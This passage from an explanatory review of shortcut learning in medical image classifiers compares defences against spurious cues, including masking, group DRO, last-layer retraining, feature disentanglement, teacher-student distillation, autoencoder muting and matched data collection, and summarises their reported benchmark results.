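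In one of these experiments, both the background and a watermark predicted the type of bird. Swapping the backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermarks lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. But worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the backgrounds swapped, to 85.8% with the watermarks randomised, and to 98.2% with both. In an artificial task with eight cues, removing four lowered accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

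When only one of the eight cues was edited, the other seven usually kept the network's answer the same, so a test that counted changed answers found no shortcut in three of five runs. Measuring how much each edit shifted the network's output, even when the answer stayed the same, revealed all eight.

On UrbanCars, exact edits to both cues raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%, which is strong evidence that the Whac-A-Mole problem can be solved when researchers know all the cues and can edit them. Steinmann and colleagues point out that most evaluations check only for known shortcuts, so a network can pass after switching to an unknown one. How shortcuts interact is also not fully settled. In Alavi's model, a cue's weight depends only on how often that cue is right, but *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for reducing several shortcuts in transformers, suggests that a weak shortcut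 may make a network rely less on a strong one.

Cues left in the images also make bad edits more harmful. Suppose some edits accidentally turn the sign of disease into its opposite while the label stays the same. In Alavi's model, the classifier still gets every group right as long as the share of such edits is below

δ = (*p* − *q*) / (2*p* − 1),

where *p* is how often the sign is right, and *q* is the probability that the remaining cues give to their answer when they all agree. In the example above, with only contrast left, δ is (0.85 − 0.80)/0.70, or about 7%. With no cues left, *q* is 0.5 and δ is 50%.

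The bird experiment tolerated fewer faulty edits. When Alavi changed only the backgrounds and 5% of the edits pasted in the wrong kind of bird, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The original calculation had predicted a tolerance of 10%. Correcting for the unequal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds lowered the prediction to 3%, but Alavi made this correction only after seeing the result.

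## How does masking compare with defences that leave the image whole?

To mask an image, developers have to know where the intended signal is. Other defences leave every pixel in place and instead use information about each image, such as whether it contains the cue or which scanner took it. They can therefore deal with cues that have no particular location, such as contrast or traces of a patient's sex. But most need some images in which the cue doesn't match the label.

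### Labelling the cue

In a set of 10,000 X-rays, half from patients with the disease, the side marker might agree with the label 95% of the time. Grouping the images by marker and label then gives two groups of 4,750 that fit the shortcut and two groups of 250 that don't.

The simplest remedy is to balance the groups by counting each exception 19 times as heavily, or sampling it 19 times as often. The marker then agrees with the label half the time, so its weight in the best classifier falls from 2.94 to zero. Developers can also discard images until each group has 250, but that leaves only 1,000 of the 10,000 images.

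Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019) describe in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

loss = max over *g* of [(1/*n*(*g*)) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)].

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, *f*(*x*) is the network's output, and the sum runs over the *n*(*g*) images in group *g*. Suppose one classifier uses only the marker and is always 95% confident. Its loss is 0.05 where the marker is right and 3.00 where it is wrong, or 0.20 on average. A second classifier uses only the sign of disease, which is right for 85% of patients, and has a loss of 0.42 in every group. Ordinary training selects the first classifier because its average loss is lower (0.20 against 0.42), while group DRO selects the second because its worst-group loss is lower (0.42 against 3.00).

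However, a large network can memorise all 500 exceptions. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so group DRO has nothing to correct, and the errors appear only on new patients. Sagawa and Hashimoto found that group DRO failed for this reason until they made memorising harder by penalising large weights more strongly or stopping training early. Worst-group accuracy then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one text task and two image tasks.

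A defence that takes less computation is to retrain only the trained network's last layer on a small balanced set. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) examined this method on Waterbirds and the skin photographs in which coloured patches appear only beside harmless lesions. With a ResNet-18, worst-group accuracy rose from 46% to 82% on Waterbirds and from 37% to 71% on skin. Average accuracy rose from 83% to 87% on Waterbirds but fell from 85% to 79% on skin.

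Retraining the last layer doesn't remove the cue from the network. Le and colleagues scored each unit in the layer below by the share of its attribution map that fell on the coloured patch. The average score was 0.40 before retraining and 0.39 after, although retraining had set 80% of the last layer's weights to zero. Attribution maps are weak evidence, but a direct intervention gave a similar result. Switching off the units that focused most on the patch raised worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 40%. When they tried to prune the patch out of the whole network, accuracy on cancers without a patch fell from 57% to 49%, so some of the pruned connections apparently also helped to recognise cancer.

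### When there are no exceptions

If all the positives come from one source and all the negatives from another, as in many early COVID-19 datasets, two of the four label-source groups are empty. Balancing cannot give more weight to exceptions, because there are none. Group DRO minimises the larger of the losses in the two remaining groups, but a classifier that detects only the source has almost no loss in either. Retraining the last layer requires a balanced set, which such data cannot provide.

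Le and colleagues measured how much the exceptions matter by changing their share in the Waterbirds training set while keeping its size fixed.

| Exceptions in training | Accuracy, landbirds on water | Accuracy, waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 84% |
| 25% | 95% | 74% |
| 5% | 78% | 46% |
| 0% | 34% | 22% |

The first few exceptions made the largest difference. Even without any exceptions, the network did better than a pure background detector, which would have got almost all of these birds wrong, so it had learned something about the birds. A last layer retrained on exceptions from elsewhere might be able to use what the network had learned.

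If the cue lies outside the region the mask keeps, and the region's outline reveals nothing about the label, masking works just as well when the cue and the label agree in every training image. This is its clearest advantage over methods that rely on cue labels, which need some images where the two disagree.

### Separating the cue from the disease

Feature disentanglement tries to store the cue and the disease in separate parts of the network. In February 2026, Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared ten ways of training a network on three tasks:

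- telling the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with the thickness of the stroke as the cue;
- detecting fluid around the lungs in CheXpert X-rays, with the patient's sex as the cue;
- detecting drusen, which are deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional scans of the eye, with an artificial filter as the cue.

The filter weakened a narrow band of fine detail across the whole scan. In all three training sets, the cue matched the label in 95% of the images.

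Most of the networks reduced each image to four numbers. The first two, *z*₁, had to predict the disease (or the digit), and the other two, *z*₂, had to predict the cue. The loss was

loss = ½(cross-entropy for the disease + cross-entropy for the cue) + λ*D*(*z*₁, *z*₂),

where *D* measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. One choice of *D*, distance correlation, checks whether images that are far apart in *z*₁ also tend to be far apart in *z*₂. Another is mutual information, which a further network has to estimate during training. The third, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the distributions of *z*₁ and *z*₂. An adversarial method instead used a single set of features and trained it to make the cue unpredictable.

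Müller and Berens also tested balancing, alone and with each of these methods. The first three columns below give the AUC on test images in which the correlation was reversed, so the cue was misleading in 95% of cases. The fourth shows how often a simple classifier correctly predicted the patient's sex from the features meant for the disease, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training | Digits | Fluid | Drusen | Sex recovered (fluid task) | Minutes of training (fluid task) |
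|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 |
| Balancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 |
| Adversarial and balancing | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and balancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 |
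| Mutual information and balancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 50% | 23 |
| MMD | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 5 |
| MMD and balancing | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% | 1 |

Balancing alone produced most of the improvement on the X-rays. Adding distance correlation raised the AUC from 0.84 to 0.85, far less than the variation between training runs. It helped more on the eye scans, where the AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.98 and varied much less from run to run. Müller and Berens recommend this combination because mutual information did about as well but took 501 minutes on the digits instead of 3.

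After balancing alone, the features meant for the disease still revealed the patient's sex 67% of the time, but the AUC was nearly as high as with the methods that hid the patient's sex. As with the probes described earlier, a network can contain a cue without relying on it much.

On the eye scans, MMD with balancing left the filter detectable from *z*₁ 96% of the time. MMD's weak results may be due to the fact that two identical sets of features have the same distribution, so the penalty can be zero even when *z*₁ and *z*₂ contain exactly the same information. Müller and Berens instead suggest that MMD is sensitive to how the features are distributed.

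The benefit also depended on how often the cue matched the label in the training images. On the digits, no method helped much until the two matched in more than 85% of images. On the eye scans, clear gains began at 90% to 93%, and on the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%.

This is good evidence that developers can reduce a network's reliance on a patient's sex, a cue that no mask could hide because its signs are spread across the whole chest. But the methods need a cue label for every training image, and the benchmark dealt with one known cue at a time. The test images also came from the same collections as the training images, so the results don't show how the networks would do at a new hospital.

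### Learning from a clean teacher

Developers who cannot label every image may still have a small set they trust. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) used such a set to train a "teacher" network. The teacher then guided a "student" network trained on the remaining images, all of which contained the shortcut.

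They attached a small classifier to many layers of both networks, so that each layer gave its own estimate of the diagnosis. The student's loss was

loss = cross-entropy + Σ KL(student's estimate, teacher's estimate),

where the sum runs over the layers and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two estimates agree. If the teacher's estimate at some layer is 70% and the student's is 99%, that layer adds 0.31 to the loss. A cue that makes the student certain too early therefore becomes costly.

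Boland and colleagues added artificial cues to X-rays for detecting a collapsed lung, and trained the teacher on 20% of the data, without the cues. The cue was faint noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or one whose position varied. The cue matched the label in every image the student saw. They tested the networks on unaltered X-rays from another institution.

| External AUC, collapsed lung | Noise | Fixed square | Moving square |
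|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training without the cue | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.737 |
| Ordinary training with the cue | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.688 |
| Hiding random patches in training | 0.424 | 0.571 | 0.730 |
| Teacher and student | 0.733 | 0.759 | 0.763 |

The student did about as well as a network that had never seen the cue. Hiding random patches failed against the noise because the remaining patches also contained it.

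The teacher's guidance worked better when it also reached the intermediate layers. On test images where the cue was present but uninformative, a student guided only at the final output had an AUC of 0.606 for noise, compared with 0.689 when the teacher also guided five intermediate layers. Penalising confident estimates in the intermediate layers, without a teacher, gave 0.635. Ordinary training gave 0.489, so the penalty achieved about three-quarters of the full method's gain without any clean images.

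Group DRO handled the noise no better than ordinary training did when 5% of the images were exceptions. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the teacher had clean data and Boland and colleagues did not tune the rival methods to their images.

Finding clean images is a more serious difficulty. The experiment used the X-rays as they were before the researchers added the cue. These could still contain natural shortcuts, including chest drains, and a teacher that relies on drains will pass that reliance on to its student. The external test would not reveal this if drains were also common in its images.

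### With few cue labels, or none

In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang look for the shortcut in a network's mistakes. Suppose a network labels both a duck on a lake and a sparrow on a lake "waterbird". Any features that the two pictures share and the network uses for that label are probably not features of waterbirds.

The method takes the list of features *v* that the network computes just before its last layer, and learns a projection *P* that keeps only part of this list. It chooses *P* so that the last layer still gives the same answer from *Pv* alone, for correct and incorrect images alike. A penalty on the distance between *Pv* and *v* stops it from inventing features that the images don't have. It then retrains the last layer to minimise

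λ × (loss on *v*) / (loss on *Pv*),

which rewards right answers from the full features and wrong ones from the suspected shortcut.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 80.3% to 90.8% on Waterbirds, from 45.6% to 83.4% for hair colour in celebrity photographs, and from 22.0% to 75.0% on CheXpert, where the groups were defined by race, sex and whether the X-ray was normal. On CheXpert, average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.0%.

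Much of this gain didn't depend on finding the shortcut. Zheng and colleagues also retrained the last layer on the same held-out images in the usual way, with class labels instead of cue labels, and reached 90.3%, 72.2% and 72.7%. Finding the shortcut added a large further gain only on the hair-colour task. The images used to look for shortcuts must include some that the network misclassifies because of the shortcut. Training images were of little use on Waterbirds because the network already classified most of them correctly, and held-out images without exceptions to the shortcut would presumably have the same problem.

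The method in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, by Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, needs only a few dozen cue labels. Single units in a network often respond to both the cue and the disease, so switching them off can also remove information about the disease. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the features as a longer list of mostly zero entries, then reconstructs the original features from that list. Its loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty on the size of the entries, which encourages each entry to represent one thing.

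The method finds the 1% of entries most correlated with the cue, sets them to zero, and passes the reconstructed features to the unchanged last layer. The table compares its worst-group accuracy with that of retraining the last layer, using 25 or 200 labelled images from each group.

| Task and network | No correction | Muting, 25 | Last layer, 25 | Muting, 200 | Last layer, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
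| Skin, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| Skin, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 57.0% |

Muting is most useful when labels are scarce and the network is a ResNet-50. It can also work when an entire group is missing. On the skin task, Ahsan and colleagues identified the entries for the coloured patch using only harmless lesions, with and without patches, and ResNet-50 still reached 74.3%. But if every positive had the cue and no negative did, the entries for the disease would correlate with the cue just as strongly, and the method could mute the disease entries instead.

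### Collecting better data

Developers can also keep the correlation out of the data. If they match every positive with a negative from the same machine and the same period, the machine no longer predicts the label. The classifier then gains nothing by using traces of the machine, such as its side marker, contrast or noise, even if those traces are inside the lungs or nobody has noticed them.

Matching can discard much of the data. Suppose scanner A supplied 500 positives and 200 negatives, and scanner B supplied 100 positives and 400 negatives. Matching keeps 200 of each from A and 100 of each from B, which is half the data. If A had supplied only positives and B only negatives, there would be no pairs to keep, and someone would have to collect new images.

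The smaller dataset may still be better. The COVID-19 classifier trained on matched patients from Henry Ford performed about as well on outside data as on its own, whereas the one trained on the pooled COVIDx collection did not. Müller and Berens warn that a large dataset alone does not protect against shortcuts, because merging data from many hospitals can introduce new correlations.

Developers can only match what someone has recorded. Records of the scanner make, the department, the beam direction and whether the machine was portable would all be useful, and could also supply cue labels for balancing or group DRO. Boland and colleagues point out that hospitals record such details inconsistently, which makes it impractical to track every possible cue.

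Matching by scanner does nothing about chest drains, because doctors put them in at every hospital. For collapsed lungs, developers would need X-rays taken before treatment, with labels that describe what is visible in each image. A consensus of radiologists who look at the X-ray is a more direct source of labels than a program that extracts them from written reports, which may mention a collapse that has already healed.

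Official rules give developers a reason to do this work. According to Boland and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires tests and monitoring for bias in high-risk systems, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks in its guidelines how developers will deal with newly discovered sources of bias. The European Union has since postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Such duties are not the same as a requirement to match positives and negatives by source.

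### What each defence needs and costs

| Defence | What developers need | Shortcuts it can reach | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input masking | The region of interest in every image | Cues outside the region, even unknown ones | Hides signs outside the region; the outline can become a cue |
| Balancing and group DRO | Cue labels for all training images, and exceptions | Labelled cues anywhere in the image | The network can memorise rare exceptions |
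| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set | Cues balanced in that set | Can use only features already learned |
| Feature disentanglement | Cue labels for all training images | Labelled cues anywhere in the image | Usually longer training |
| Teacher and student | A trusted set without the cue | Cues absent from that set | The teacher passes on its own shortcuts |
| ShortcutProbe | Held-out images with revealing mistakes | Cues behind those mistakes, even unnamed ones | Can lower average accuracy |
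| Muting | A few dozen cue labels | Cues that the autoencoder can separate | Weaker with AlexNet |
| Matched data | Records of how each image was taken | All traces of the matched factor | Discards images or requires new ones |

Masking is the better choice when the cue and the label always agree and the cue clearly lies outside the region of interest. For contrast or a patient's sex, balancing the training data is more promising, provided the cue and the label disagree in some images. Developers can also combine the two, for instance by masking the side marker and balancing the data across scanners.

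The experiments don't establish which defence works best overall. Müller and Berens mention masking but did not test it, and Boland and colleagues hid random patches, which is not equivalent to using a mask around the lungs. The external COVID-19 and tuberculosis tests described earlier compared input masking with attribution penalties, but both methods need masks.

Results from a newer attribution penalty don't help settle the question. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, report that it raised a chest X-ray classifier's F1 score from 0.899 to 0.931. But they trained and tested the classifier on images from the same pooled collection, and they made flipped and rotated copies of some X-rays before splitting the data, so versions of one image could be in both the training and test sets.

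Comparing scores from separate papers is no better, even when they use the same benchmark. On the two-class Waterbirds task, before any correction, the ResNet-18 that Le and colleagues trained had a worst-group accuracy of 46%, while the fine-tuned transformer in the two-stage masking study had 95.8%. That difference of about 50 points is larger than the 36 points that retraining the last layer added for the ResNet-18.
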